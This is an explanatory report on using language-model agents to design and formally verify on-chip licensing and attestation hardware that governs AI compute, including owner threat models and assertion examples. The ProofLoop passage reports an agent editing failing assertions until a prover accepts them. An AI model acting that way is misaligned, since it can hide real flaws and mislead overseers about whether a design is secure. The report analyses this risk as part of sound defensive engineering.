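# AI-assisted security engineering of on-chip governance hardware and firmware

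## On-chip governance mechanisms and what must be secured

On-chip governance mechanisms are functions of an AI chip, or of the low-level software that controls it, that report on the chip's use, limit that use or make it depend on a licence. These chips are accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100, on which companies train and run large AI models. A government might use such a function to find smuggled chips or to check a developer's statement about the size of a training run. Two rival states might use it to confirm that each is keeping an agreement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons for governing AI through computing power rather than data or algorithms: large training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity, which outsiders can detect; a state can refuse to sell chips; and computing operations are easy to count.

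All of this depends on the mechanism resisting attacks by the chip's owner. A location report that the owner can forge may be worse than none, since an inspector might believe it. Much of the work of securing a mechanism is slow, ordinary engineering, such as designing circuits, writing firmware, proving properties of both, looking for flaws, and measuring how much information leaks. AI systems already do part of that work elsewhere in the chip and software industries. How much time they could save here depends on which parts must be secure and against whom.

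### What the mechanisms do and what they consist of

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), written after a workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy, describes four uses that recur in the proposals. A chip could sign a statement of how much computation it has done, so that an auditor would not need to see the model or the data. It could confirm which other chips share its fast network and reject connections beyond a permitted number. It could prove its approximate location. It could also stop or slow down when its owner has no valid licence, a scheme known as offline licensing.

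All four depend on the same few parts. The root of trust is the small piece of a chip that holds the chip's keys and checks its firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls the chip) before that firmware runs. Every later check relies on it. On the H100, it starts from keys that Nvidia fuses onto the chip at manufacture. Secure boot is the firmware check, which lets the chip run only firmware with a valid signature from the manufacturer. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II* of a longer study of hardware guarantees, add rollback protection, in which the chip also compares the firmware's version number with a value in secure memory so that an owner cannot return to an old release with a known vulnerability.

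These signatures use a pair of keys. Whoever holds the private key can sign a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce one.

Attestation uses the same mathematics, but with the chip as the signer. The chip generates a key pair and shares the public key. It then measures something, such as which firmware it has loaded or how many clock cycles have passed, and signs the result. An outsider can use the public key to confirm that the result came from that chip and was not altered in transit, but the signature does not show that the measurement was accurate.

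Meters can count arithmetic operations, memory traffic, energy or time. O'Gara and colleagues report an argument for counting clock cycles, which are easy to count, comparatively hard to tamper with and a fair proxy for how much training a chip has done. The H100 already has counters for many such quantities, but Ansari considers them the weakest foundation against a hostile owner because firmware can reach them and Nvidia designed them for debugging. A licensing scheme combines a meter with a signed licence and a throttle, which cuts performance when the licence runs out. One proposal from the research organisation RAND would slow an unlicensed chip to 1 per cent of its normal speed. Intel already runs a commercial scheme of this type, Intel On Demand, which sells customers licences to unlock certain chip features.

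Location checks rely on the speed of light. A landmark server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs and returns it, and the delay gives an estimate of the distance. Several landmarks together narrow the position to a region. An owner can delay a reply, but this only makes the chip look farther away. A private fibre line is a bigger problem because it can make the chip look nearer than it is if the estimate assumed the indirect routes of the public internet.

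The most ambitious proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), bundles these functions into an added device. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne et al., 2025) describes a guarantee processor that sits between the AI chip and everything outside it and can read all data passing in or out. A secure enclosure surrounds both. If someone breaks into it, a separate circuit wipes the keys and can blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. The owner could use the guarantee processor to prove that a model took less than a given amount of computation without revealing the exact figure. Alternatively, a regulator or a quorum of states could load rules for it to enforce. The processor could also block the AI chip unless the owner installs firmware updates regularly, for example every three months.

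### Three ways of building them

The quickest way to add on-chip governance is to write new firmware for existing chips. Nvidia's accelerators reportedly contain between 10 and 40 small control processors each, and Petrie and Aarne consider such processors promising hosts because they have direct access to the chip's state and sit on the same piece of silicon. Engineers have to write the licence check, fit it into a large body of existing code and show that neither contains an exploitable flaw. They also need the manufacturer's cooperation, since only the manufacturer can sign the firmware, and outside auditors will struggle to confirm what firmware does on a proprietary chip. The scheme depends on secure boot, which has a well-known physical weakness. An attacker can replace the firmware and then disturb the supply voltage at the exact moment of the signature check, and on a chip without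 defences the check may wrongly pass.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes moving the check into the silicon and repeating it thousands of times across the chip. Engineers design one small circuit, but they have to get it right before tape-out, when the finished design goes off for manufacture and nobody can change its circuits any more. They also have to place the copies so that no useful path through the chip avoids them, and audit the layout to confirm it. This approach does not help with chips already in use.

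A separate guarantee processor requires the most parts. Besides the processor and its firmware, engineers must supply a reliable clock, a random-number generator, a secure update process, cryptography fast enough for the data stream, and an enclosure that resists tampering while dissipating a great deal of heat. However, the processor is small enough for outsiders to inspect. Engineers can also start from existing designs, and Ansari notes that the flexHEG proposal recommends open-source roots of trust such as OpenTitan and Caliptra. The processor might replace the network card, which data centres already swap. But a current card handles up to 800 gigabits a second, and nobody has published how much performance is lost when all of a chip's traffic passes through a checker.

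Ansari contrasts redundancy with concentration. Thousands of scattered blocks share no protective barrier, while a guarantee processor has one but is a single point of failure. The trusted computing base, meaning everything that must be correct for the security claim to hold, is more useful for judging how much of the engineering AI could take over. For an embedded block, this is one circuit of roughly nine thousand logic gates, plus its placement. For firmware on an existing chip, it includes the boot process, the control processor and all other code that could overwrite the licence check. A guarantee processor's base falls somewhere between the two if its designers are disciplined, and it grows as the processor enforces more sophisticated rules.

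### An attacker who owns the chip

Chip security has traditionally protected users, their data and their keys. O'Gara and colleagues point out that here the users themselves may be the attackers, which removes most of the protections a firmware engineer normally relies on. An ordinary attacker comes in over a network, risks discovery with each attempt and loses access when the owner installs a patch. The owner of a governed chip can attack it in a laboratory, controlling its power, clock, temperature and connections. They can restart it as often as they like and destroy some chips to learn how to unlock others. They also have no reason to install a patch that closes a hole they are using, which is why compulsory updates matter in the flexHEG design. Existing products are not designed to resist this kind of attacker. The H100's protections isolate cloud customers from one another but, according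 to a RAND report cited by Ansari, "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

Designers have to choose how strong an attacker to plan for. Petrie's main case is a secret project with a billion dollars and hardware expertise but no state backing, and his ambitious case is a state that openly tries to unlock its chips. Ansari divides attackers into three tiers. Companies that want to avoid fees or reporting would mostly look for logical flaws, such as weak secure boot or errors in the code that validates licences. Well-funded groups in permissive countries could also glitch the chip's voltage and measure its power use, with equipment that anyone can buy. States can rewire a chip with a focused ion beam, and may also be able to plant a backdoor at the design house or the factory.

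For policy, the important measure is the cost per unlocked chip. Petrie aims to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, a sensible threshold given that frontier developers train on tens of thousands. An ion-beam attack must be repeated on every chip, and Ansari finds it economically implausible across thousands of them, even for a state. A flaw in the logic or firmware may be expensive to find, but reusing it costs almost nothing, and whoever finds it can share the method with every owner of the same model. A modest coding error can therefore do more damage to a governance scheme than a laboratory attack.

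Petrie argues that using thousands of blocks reverses the usual odds in security. Normally the defender has to win every time and the attacker only once, but here the attacker must defeat most of the blocks without damaging the chip around them. This argument is convincing for ion beams and fairly convincing for voltage glitches, which are unreliable and would have to succeed in thousands of places at moments that each block can randomise. It does not work for a design error, because ten thousand copies of a faulty circuit share the fault and the same attack works on all of them. Petrie's remedy is to use several block designs, cryptographic algorithms and physical layouts. That is probably right, but it multiplies the amount of design that somebody has to verify.

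Ansari's standard is that circumventing these schemes should cost companies and private groups more than complying with them, and that an attack by a state should leave traces for inspectors to find, much as nuclear safeguards work. The schemes don't have to be unbreakable, but a scheme meets neither requirement if it is open to a cheap attack that owners can copy and that leaves no trace.

### The licence block

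The running example is the licence block from Petrie's design, together with the firmware that serves it. The block lets the chip compute only while its owner holds a valid licence. It is a dead man's switch that stops the chip when approvals stop arriving. Nobody has to send an "off" signal, which a smuggled chip in a shielded room would never receive. One cycle runs as follows.

1. At power-on the block's allowance counter stands at zero and the gate on computation stays shut.
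2. A random-number generator inside the block produces a nonce, a 128-bit number for one use only.
3. Firmware passes the nonce out of the chip, and the owner forwards it to the authoriser, who might be a domestic regulator or a group of states.
4. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence for that nonce with a private key that it keeps on its own premises.
5. The owner returns the licence, and the block checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer has wired permanently into the circuit.
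6. If the signature is valid, the counter rises by a set amount. Each authorised operation lowers it by one, and at zero the gate shuts again.

The gate is a small function that the chip cannot work without. Petrie suggests part of the logic for addition, or a switch that sends data packets left or right. An attacker who simply cuts out the block also loses that function.

The nonce prevents an owner from reusing an old licence, which would work again if the nonce repeated. Petrie puts the chance that a fresh nonce matches any of 36 trillion earlier ones at about 10⁻²⁵, so an owner who could draw a million new nonces every second would need about 300 billion years to find a match. This estimate holds only if the random number generator is sound. An owner who biased it could find a match much sooner, so Petrie combines several sources of randomness. Another version uses no randomness and instead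 forms the nonce from a block's unique number and a count of the licences the block has used. It records the count by burning one tiny fuse per licence, and about 2,000 fuses cover daily licences for five years.

Size is a minor obstacle. A compact signature checker takes about 9,000 gates and the random-number generator as few as 70 transistors, which brings a block to roughly 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would then fill about half a per cent of an H100. Ansari suspects that this budget is too tight once designers add glitch detectors and the circuitry that hides secrets from power measurements. Petrie's main design doesn't need that circuitry because the chip has no secret to hide, but glitch detectors and duplicate counters do take up room. If they made each block five times as large, the ten thousand would fill 2.5 per cent of the chip, which a manufacturer would notice.

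In this version, the firmware only delivers messages. Faulty firmware might leave the owner with an idle chip, but no message it delivers should be able to open the gate. In the version for existing chips, the firmware itself checks the signature and keeps the count, so a single error in it may be enough to open the gate.

### What must stay secret and what must merely be correct

None of the six steps requires the chip to keep a secret. Anyone can know the public key, the owner already handles the nonce and the licence, and the authoriser holds the only key worth stealing. Other parts of a governance scheme do need secrets stored on the chip.

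| Part | Secret on the chip | What the chip must do correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | None | Reject unsigned or outdated firmware |
| Licence check with a public key | None | Accept only a valid signature on the current nonce |
| Nonce generator | None | Never repeat a value |
| Allowance counter and gate | None | Rise only after a valid licence; shut at zero |
| Licence check with a shared key | The shared key | The same as with a public key |
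| Attestation | The chip's private key | Measure truthfully, then sign |
| Location check | The chip's private key | Sign each challenge without delay |

A side channel is a physical or timing effect, such as the chip's power use, that reveals secret data. It doesn't help an attacker defeat a public-key licence check. Fault injection, which means disturbing the chip so that it miscalculates or skips a step, remains dangerous because it can make the check accept a licence it should reject. Attestation has to withstand both attacks, since an owner who extracts a chip's private key can sign false statements. To defeat a location check, for example, the owner can load the key onto a second device, leave that device in a permitted country and ship the real chip elsewhere. O'Gara and colleagues therefore conclude that such schemes need keys that chip owners cannot read.

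Some licence blocks may also need to store secrets. A large quantum computer might one day forge public-key signatures, so Petrie proposes adding blocks that do not rely on them. One type shares a 256-bit key with the authoriser. Another uses no cryptography. It stores 10,000 secret bits, which the authoriser also holds, and each nonce specifies 50 that the licence must contain. A hundred licences over five years would expose at most 5,000 bits. An attacker who had recorded them all would still have to guess about 25 of the 50 bits in a new request. Trying all of the roughly 34 million combinations would take about a year with a one-second delay on each attempt. The estimate holds only while the owner cannot read the remaining bits directly. These blocks therefore protect against forged signatures but depend on the physical security of the stored secrets.

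### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari's April 2026 paper is the fullest attempt to sort the proposals by readiness. It grades 20 mechanisms (seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement) on a four-point scale: currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, and speculative. Some receive two grades because their variants differ. The main finding is that the mechanisms an international treaty would need most are among the least mature. These include on-chip metering of computation, cryptographic proof of what a training run did, and hardware off-switches. Most of the deployable mechanisms are not on the chip: cloud billing records, electricity monitoring, inspections and export controls. The grades are best read as a summary of expert opinion, because they come from a review of published work and not from device tests. Where sources disagreed,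 the paper uses the more cautious verdict.

Remote attestation is graded as near-term when it builds on the commercial features of today's chips, but as a research problem when it must withstand a state that physically possesses the chip. The function is the same in both cases, but the security needed to resist such a state is still missing.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, finds that location checks by network signal, backed by physical inspections, are feasible at a non-trivial cost but have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would require exported AI chips to have some means of revealing illegal diversion. The Semiconductor Industry Association called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman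 who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026); Nvidia did not confirm this. The March 2026 committee text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the government up to a year to impose the requirement and counts periodic on-site audits as a security mechanism, so the law could take effect without any change to a chip. In early December 2026 the bill was still one of several chip bills that legislators hoped to attach to the annual defence bill, and Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed news that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee now supported a slate of such measures.

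### How engineers write and check a design

Engineers write a chip's logic as source code at the register-transfer level, or RTL. The code specifies what each register, a small storage element on the chip, will hold after the next clock tick, given what all the registers hold now. Software tools turn the RTL into gates and then into a physical layout for the factory. Firmware is ordinary program code that the manufacturer can replace after sale, but a mistake in the RTL of a licence block remains for the life of the chip.

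Testing means running a design on chosen inputs and looking at the results. It finds many errors but cannot show that none remain: a 128-bit nonce alone has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a design meets a precise statement of its behaviour, the specification, in every case that the mathematical model covers. Engineers often write the specification as a set of assertions, which are rules that a tool can read. Two for the licence block might be:

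- Whenever the allowance is zero, the gate is shut.
- The allowance rises only when the signature check has just succeeded on a licence for the current nonce.

A model checker automatically explores the possible states of a design and either proves that a given rule holds or returns a sequence of inputs that breaks it. When the design is too intricate for this, as with the arithmetic of a signature scheme or a whole operating-system kernel, people write the proof in a proof assistant such as Rocq, Lean or Isabelle. The proof assistant's own kernel, a small trusted program, then checks each step the same way whether a human or a machine wrote the proof.

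A proof covers only the rules someone has thought to state and the effects its model includes. The two rules above both hold for a block that keeps the same nonce after accepting a licence, so its owner could reuse one licence forever. Preventing that takes a third rule, that the nonce changes after each use. The model also leaves out voltage, so the proof does not cover a voltage glitch that flips a bit. O'Gara and colleagues doubt that exhaustive proof is feasible for every component under every condition, and recommend it for the most security-critical components.

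A coding agent is a language model that writes code or proofs, runs tools on them and revises its work over many steps. Hardware and firmware verification suits such agents better than many tasks because the tools return definite results, such as a compile error, an input on which a rule fails or the line where a proof breaks. An agent can use each result in its next attempt without waiting for a person.

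For the licence block and the parts around it, the engineering comes to the following jobs.

- Write specifications that exclude every way of computing without a licence, and have people who know the attacks review them.
- Check the RTL against those specifications before tape-out, and confirm that no path through the chip avoids the gates.
- Verify the firmware that boots the chip, rejects old versions, carries licences and, on existing chips, checks them.
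- Prove the isolation underneath, so that other code on the same processor cannot overwrite the counter or read a key.
- Search for flaws in everything that nobody has proved, including drivers, management firmware and the processors themselves.
- Measure what leaks wherever the chip holds a private key, and harden the signature check against induced faults.
- Build enclosures that detect tampering, compare finished chips with the approved design, and protect the authoriser's signing keys, since a thief who had them could license every chip in the world.

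## Checking the chip's logic before manufacture

The maker of a licence block has until tape-out to find errors in it. Engineers list what needs protecting, work out how an attacker could reach it, write tests and assertions, simulate the design, run a model checker, read the traces of any failures and repair the RTL. Language models now help with every step, and at most steps a conventional tool accepts or rejects their output.

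| Step | What a language model does | What settles the matter |
|---|---|---|
| List the assets | Proposes signals and data worth protecting | Engineers' judgement |
| Model the threats | Matches parts of the design to known types of flaw | Engineers' judgement |
| Plan and run tests | Drafts the plan and the test code | The simulator, for the inputs tried |
| Write assertions | Turns requirements into formal rules | The compiler, for syntax; engineers, for meaning |
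| Model-check | Suggests helper facts and ways to split the problem | The model checker |
| Read a counterexample | Traces the failure back to a likely cause | Engineers, who decide whether it could happen |
| Repair | Edits the RTL | The simulator and model checker, run again |

No tool checks the first two rows. If the list of assets leaves out the debug port, every later test and proof can succeed while the port stays open.

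### Finding what to protect and how to test it

In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used an automated agent for the early steps of security verification on NVDLA, Nvidia's open-source AI accelerator design. They chose the CSB master, a module that receives configuration requests and forwards them to the accelerator's internal units. The agent listed five assets, including the handshake that accepts a request, the data in the request and the logic that decodes its address. It matched them to entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of flaw, and focused on access control that is too coarse.

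Two facts in the RTL shaped the threat model. A request is 50 bits long, with 16 bits for an address, 32 for data and two flags, so it has no field for the sender's identity or privileges. The module's "ready" signal is also always on. The agent planned 31 requests: four writes to memory-related units, one read, one write to each of 18 addresses, and eight writes in quick succession. In simulation, 30 reached an internal unit without any local privilege check. The module also accepted the remaining request, which went to an address that belongs to no unit, and passed it to a dummy destination.

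A single missing check explains all 30, so the figure is not a failure rate. Whether the missing check matters depends on the rest of the chip. A company that builds NVDLA into a product can put a filter in front of this port so that only trusted firmware reaches it, so Hasan and colleagues limit their conclusion to the module. Showing a system vulnerability would require getting a request from untrusted software to this port on a complete design. They suggest filtering requests before they reach the module, adding the sender's identity to each request, or making the ready signal depend on an authorisation check.

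Fewer of those options work for on-chip governance. The chip's owner runs the host computer and its drivers, so a filter in that software would give no protection against the owner. If designers placed a licence counter behind a port like this one, the check would have to be in the chip.

Test code is more reliable when the model writes less of it. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) describes HAVEN, a system in which the model plans the test environment and fixed templates produce the code. All the environments it generated compiled. But a test can exercise a line of RTL without detecting a wrong result, so stronger evaluations plant errors in a correct design and count how many the tests catch, a method called mutation testing.

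### Turning the licence rule into assertions

The requirement for the licence block is "no computation without a valid licence". A model checker needs it as a statement about named signals. Suppose the RTL contains these:

- `allowance`, an unsigned 32-bit counter of the operations that the chip may still perform
- `op_fire`, which is high on any clock tick when the gated arithmetic starts an operation
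- `lic_ok`, which is high for one tick when the signature check accepts a licence for the current nonce
- `nonce`, the 128-bit number that the next licence must match
- `rst_n`, which is low while the block is in reset
- `dbg_en`, which is high while a debugger is connected

Engineers usually write hardware rules in SystemVerilog Assertions. In this language, `A |-> B` means that whenever A holds on a clock tick, B must hold on the same tick. With `|=>`, B must hold on the next one. A first attempt at the licence rule might be:

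```
assert property (@(posedge clk) (allowance < 0) |-> !op_fire);
```

The rule reads as "no operation starts once the allowance has run out", but an unsigned counter can't fall below zero, so the condition on the left is never true and the rule never forbids anything. It still compiles, and a model checker will prove it even for a block whose gate is permanently open. Engineers call such a proof vacuous. Formal tools can catch it by searching for a reachable state where the left-hand condition is true and warning if there is none.

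A second attempt corrects the comparison but adds an exemption:

```
assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (!rst_n || dbg_en)
  (allowance == 0) |-> !op_fire);
```

The `disable iff` clause suspends the rule during reset and debugging. Engineers routinely add such clauses because signals take odd values during reset and debuggers change registers on purpose. But the owner of a governed chip may control both reset and debugging. If the gate is open during reset, an owner who can hold the licence block in reset while the rest of the chip runs can compute without a licence. A debug mode that bypasses the gate would allow the same thing, and neither flaw would violate the suspended rule.

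AI tools can leave a chip's behavior during reset unchecked by default. *Assertain* (Tarek, Saha et al., 2026) describes an assertion generator that instructs its model to disable every assertion during reset. This is sensible for most designs because it prevents many false alarms, but it is wrong for a circuit whose attacker can control the reset line.

A better set has no exemptions:

```
// Reset empties the allowance
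assert property (@(posedge clk) !rst_n |-> allowance == 0);
// An empty allowance stops computation
assert property (@(posedge clk) (allowance == 0) |-> !op_fire);
// Only an accepted licence can raise the allowance
assert property (@(posedge clk) !lic_ok |=> allowance <= $past(allowance));
// Each operation uses some allowance
assert property (@(posedge clk) (op_fire && !lic_ok)
  |=> allowance < $past(allowance));
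// Accepting a licence retires its nonce
assert property (@(posedge clk) lic_ok |=> nonce != $past(nonce));
// The chip can compute at all
cover property (@(posedge clk) op_fire);
```

The last line checks reachability, because a block that never computes would otherwise satisfy all five rules. The rules no longer name debug mode because they apply in every mode, provided that the engineers include the debug port and reset in the model and let the tool drive both freely. Formal runs often start just after reset and then keep it inactive, which would reintroduce the exemption by leaving later resets unchecked.

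Even this set does not cover arithmetic that a designer forgot to route through the gate, because it limits `op_fire`. For that, engineers can use a formal check of information flow, which searches for routes by which data can travel from one part of a design to another without permission, and returns any it finds. *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions* (Paria, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) includes this check among its methods. The set also does not cap how much allowance a licence adds. It relies on `lic_ok`, so somebody has to prove separately that the signature check accepts only valid signatures.

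### How well models write assertions

Assertain first has a model sort the design into one of 13 categories, each with a list of typical CWE weaknesses. The user picks threats, which also have lists of weaknesses, and the tool keeps the weaknesses that appear on both. For each remaining weakness, it gives GPT-5 the complete RTL and asks for assertions several times. A second model then removes any assertions that refer to signals the design does not contain.

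Assertain produced 395 correct assertions across 11 designs, 61 per cent more than the 245 from GPT-5 alone. The designs included a door lock, a small processor and a deliberately flawed encryption circuit. Assertain also covered 59 per cent more types of weakness and detected 68 per cent more architectural flaws. These figures show that structured prompting increases the same model's output, but they are weaker evidence about quality. Tarek and colleagues do not explain how they judged functional correctness, and for every design they report identical percentages for assertions that compile and assertions that are functionally correct. On three of the larger designs, GPT-5 alone made no errors, while between 5 and 12 per cent of Assertain's assertions were wrong.

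The matching step could also fail on a licence block. In the lists that Tarek and colleagues print, the category for security and cryptographic blocks shares no weakness with fault injection or either of the two access-control threats. The tool stops when it finds no overlap, so it would produce no assertions for these three threats. It would produce assertions about confidentiality, but the main licence block has no secrets to protect.

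In a more encouraging case study, Assertain wrote a rule for a small password checker that required a fresh challenge for each attempt. The rule failed because the stored value never changes, and the tool reported a risk of replay. A licence block that keeps its nonce after use has the same flaw. Nobody had listed a fresh challenge as a requirement, so the model added a check that translating an existing specification would have missed. However, a failed assertion may now mean a design flaw, a missing protection or a mistaken rule, and an engineer has to work out which.

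Rajabi, Yang and Patnaik (2026) reasoned in *STELLAR* that assertions depend more on the structure of the logic than on signal names. Their system reduces each piece of RTL to a description of its branches and assignments, finds pieces with a similar structure in a library of about 10,000 examples, and gives the model the assertions that accompany them. It also counts the possible paths through the code and instructs the model to write one assertion for each. Without this help, GPT-4o mini covered all paths in code with two paths but only 38 per cent of the paths in code with eight.

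Rajabi and colleagues then tried three complete designs: a serial port (UART), an I2C bus controller and the SHA-3 hash function.

| Design | Assertions that compile, model alone | With STELLAR | Logic that assertions touch, model alone | With STELLAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UART | 55.3% | 89.7% | 67.0% | 85.7% |
| I2C controller | 75.0% | 95.2% | 37.7% | 81.3% |
| SHA-3 | 67.2% | 90.9% | 49.5% | 78.3% |

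The last two columns measure the share of the design that can influence the signals in the assertions. The tests used small models that were already old in 2026, so the compilation rates are weak evidence about current models. The method may stay useful for longer, since a company with years of reviewed assertions can reuse them. Its weakness for security work is that a model that writes one rule per path through the existing code will tend to describe what the code does, including its mistakes.

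Giving the model feedback from a prover raises the scores further and makes this problem worse. In *From Language to Logic*, Mashnoor, Kamali and Azar (2026) built ProofLoop, an agent that first looks up facts about the design, such as which registers share a reset, and then sends its assertions to Cadence's JasperGold prover. If a proof fails, the agent receives the error message or counterexample and tries again, for up to three rounds. With an open model of 35 billion parameters, the share of assertions that JasperGold could prove on 192 benchmark designs rose from 43.2 to 82.0 per cent.

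The agent recovered from 59 per cent of syntax failures, but when the prover found an assertion to be false, it fully recovered in only 20 of 101 cases. "Recovered" means that the agent edited the assertion until the prover accepted it. That is the right repair if the design is sound, but if the assertion failed because the design has a flaw, editing it hides the flaw. An agent working on a licence block should therefore not be free to change an assertion just because the RTL violates it.

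### From compiling to capturing intent

An October 2026 survey by Zheng and colleagues explains what the usual measurements of assertions establish. Compiling an assertion shows that a tool can run it. A proof shows that it agrees with the RTL under the engineers' assumptions. Coverage shows how much of the design the assertions apply to, and mutation testing shows whether they catch particular planted errors. None of these measurements shows that an assertion expresses what the designer wanted.

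The faulty licence rules show that a rule can pass several checks and still be wrong. The vacuous rule compiles and has a proof. The rule with the reset exemption also refers to the right signals, and it would catch a planted error that left the gate open in normal operation. Its flaw would appear only if someone planted an error that occurs during reset.

The benchmarks are weakest on this last point. Experts wrote only 79 of the 571 cases in FVEval, which ProofLoop used; the rest come from machine-generated descriptions or synthetic designs. AssertLLM2, one of the more demanding sets, has 83 real designs of at least 200 lines each and scores assertions by compilation, proof, coverage and mutation. Zheng and colleagues point out that most evaluations also judge assertions one at a time. A licence block needs a complete set of them, including the nonce rule, which is easy to forget.

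One way to keep the rules from inheriting the RTL's mistakes is to write them before the RTL, or at least to keep the RTL away from the model that writes them. Such rules are harder to write because a specification rarely names the signals or the exact clock cycles. The extra work seems worthwhile for something as small as a licence block, since people can agree on a short list of signals in advance.

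### What a model checker can and cannot prove

A circuit with *n* bits of storage has up to 2ⁿ states, and this exponential growth is called state explosion. The licence block's counter and nonce alone hold 160 bits, giving about 10⁴⁸ combinations before counting the signature check. Modern model checkers avoid listing every state by turning the design and the rule into a large logical formula and having a solver search for values that break the rule. This works well for control logic but badly for the long chains of arithmetic in a signature scheme.

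The simplest such search is bounded. The tool copies the circuit's logic once for each clock tick, up to some limit, and looks for a violation within that many ticks. If it finds none in 100 ticks, the rule holds for every possible input over the first 100 ticks from the starting state. On a chip that runs at a billion ticks a second, that is a ten-millionth of a second. The check would miss an error that appears only when a 32-bit counter wraps round after four billion operations. Bounded checks are good at finding bugs, but a licence block needs proofs that hold for any number of ticks.

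Induction proves that a rule always holds by showing that it holds at the start and that, if it holds on one tick, it must hold on the next. The second part covers every state that obeys the rule, including states the circuit can never reach, and these can make the proof fail. Suppose the block keeps two copies of its allowance, as a defence against faults, and opens the gate according to the second copy. The proof fails because the tool includes a state in which the first copy is zero and the second is not. It succeeds once someone adds the fact that the two copies always agree. Such a helper fact is called an invariant, and finding the right ones has traditionally taken an expert.

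Language models suit this work because the tool has to prove each invariant before relying on it, so a wrong suggestion wastes only some computing time. Zheng and colleagues describe a system called CIII, which shows the model the imagined state that blocked a proof, asks for an invariant that rules it out, and tests the answer. Its developers used it to verify several RISC-V processors. Other researchers use models to split a design into modules, prove facts about each, and combine the results.

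Assumptions need much more caution than invariants, because the tool accepts them without proof and ignores any behaviour that violates them. Examples are "reset stays off" and "the debug port is idle". A mistaken assumption makes proofs easier and excludes the cases an attacker would look for. A model may propose any number of invariants, but people should approve each assumption.

To prove the rules about the allowance, engineers can take out the signature check and treat `lic_ok` as an input that might go high at any time. This removes most of the arithmetic from the problem. If the rules hold for the simplified circuit, they also hold for the real one, because the simplified circuit allows everything the real one can do and more. However, the tool may report counterexamples that the real circuit could never produce.

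### Reading the counterexample and repairing the design

Suppose the nonce register resets to zero and stays there until the random-number generator delivers a value. The model checker finds a violation of the nonce rule within a few ticks. The block comes out of reset with nonce zero, accepts a licence for nonce zero, and is reset again, which returns the nonce to zero. If this can happen, an owner who once obtained a licence for nonce zero could use the chip forever by resetting it and reusing that licence.

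An owner who can stall the generator, perhaps by interfering with its power, could reproduce this trace on a real chip, because the zero would stay in place until the signature check finished. An engineer might otherwise dismiss the trace, since a real check takes many ticks and the generator would normally have replaced the zero by then. A language model could probably suggest the simple repair, which is to refuse every licence until a fresh nonce has arrived. Whether the trace deserves a repair depends on what the attacker can do to the generator, and the RTL does not include that information.

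The tool will then return a trace in which the generator delivers the same number twice, because the tool treats random bits as free inputs. Engineers have to exclude such traces with an assumption about the generator. The nonce rule also compares each value only with the one before it, so it does not rule out a repeat later in the chip's life.

Real counterexamples can involve hundreds of signals. FVDebug, another system in the survey by Zheng and colleagues, turns a failed proof into a graph showing which signal changes caused which others, then uses a model to generate arguments for and against each possible cause. On 38 test cases, its first proposed repair worked 71 per cent of the time, and at least one of five proposed repairs worked in 87 per cent of cases. Its developers also tried it on larger designs, including an industrial one, but only to diagnose failures.

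A model's ability to repair errors in a design depends on what the specification contains. One group gave a model the specifications of three OpenTitan modules and planted 30 errors. The model repaired all 25 that changed the logic but none of the five that changed a constant, because those constants were not in the specifications. A licence block also relies on constants, such as the allowance per licence and the manufacturer's public key. A wrong allowance could make one licence last for years, and neither the compiler nor the five rules above would detect it.

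*HWE-Bench* (Cui, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measured repair on a larger scale, using 417 bugs that developers had already fixed in six open-source hardware projects. For each bug, an agent received a description and the entire code base, and had up to six hours to make a failing test pass. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did best, repairing 70.7 per cent of the bugs, including 157 of 245 in OpenTitan and 15 of 16 in Caliptra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 repaired 156 and 14 in those two projects. Both models date from early 2026, so current ones probably do better.

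The two models differed more in which files they edited. On average, 93 per cent of the files that Claude Opus 4.6 edited were ones the human developers had also changed, compared with 62 per cent for GPT-5.4. Unnecessary edits are a bigger problem in a security chip close to tape-out than in ordinary software, because somebody has to review every edit and run the proofs again. The agents also started from a bug report, which designers may not have for a flaw that an attacker wants to keep hidden.

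### Commercial agents and industrial scale

Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens sell most of the simulators and formal tools that chip companies use, and all three now market AI agents that operate these tools. They advertise the agents mainly as a way to save engineering time. Their claims may well be accurate, but they do not show how many flaws an agent leaves in a design, which a regulator would want to know.

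The published measurements come from research systems that run on the same commercial tools, such as ProofLoop, which was tested with Cadence's prover, and Saarthi. Saarthi takes a specification through planning, assertion writing, proof and failure analysis, and calls in an engineer when its agents get stuck. Zheng and colleagues put its rate of full automation at about 40 per cent. Neither system's results show how well a vendor's current product would perform, because that product may have a stronger model and better access to the tool.

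The other gap is scale. Many of the benchmark designs have a few hundred lines of RTL, and one of the more ambitious test generators in the survey reached about 1,600. In HWE-Bench, the best agent repaired over 90 per cent of bugs in two small processor cores but 64 per cent in OpenTitan, whose repository has 1.5 million lines of code. Cui and colleagues attribute the difference more to project scope and bug types than to size alone. Agents had trouble finding the fault, reasoning about hardware behaviour, and keeping the RTL, configuration files and tests consistent.

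These results are encouraging for embedded licence blocks, because a circuit of nine thousand gates and some control logic is closer to the benchmark designs than to a complete accelerator. The results don't cover the chip-wide problem of checking that thousands of copies are placed where no useful computation can avoid them. A proof about RTL also doesn't cover everything that design tools add later, such as the test circuits that let a factory read and write a chip's registers. Engineers have to check those additions in the finished circuit.

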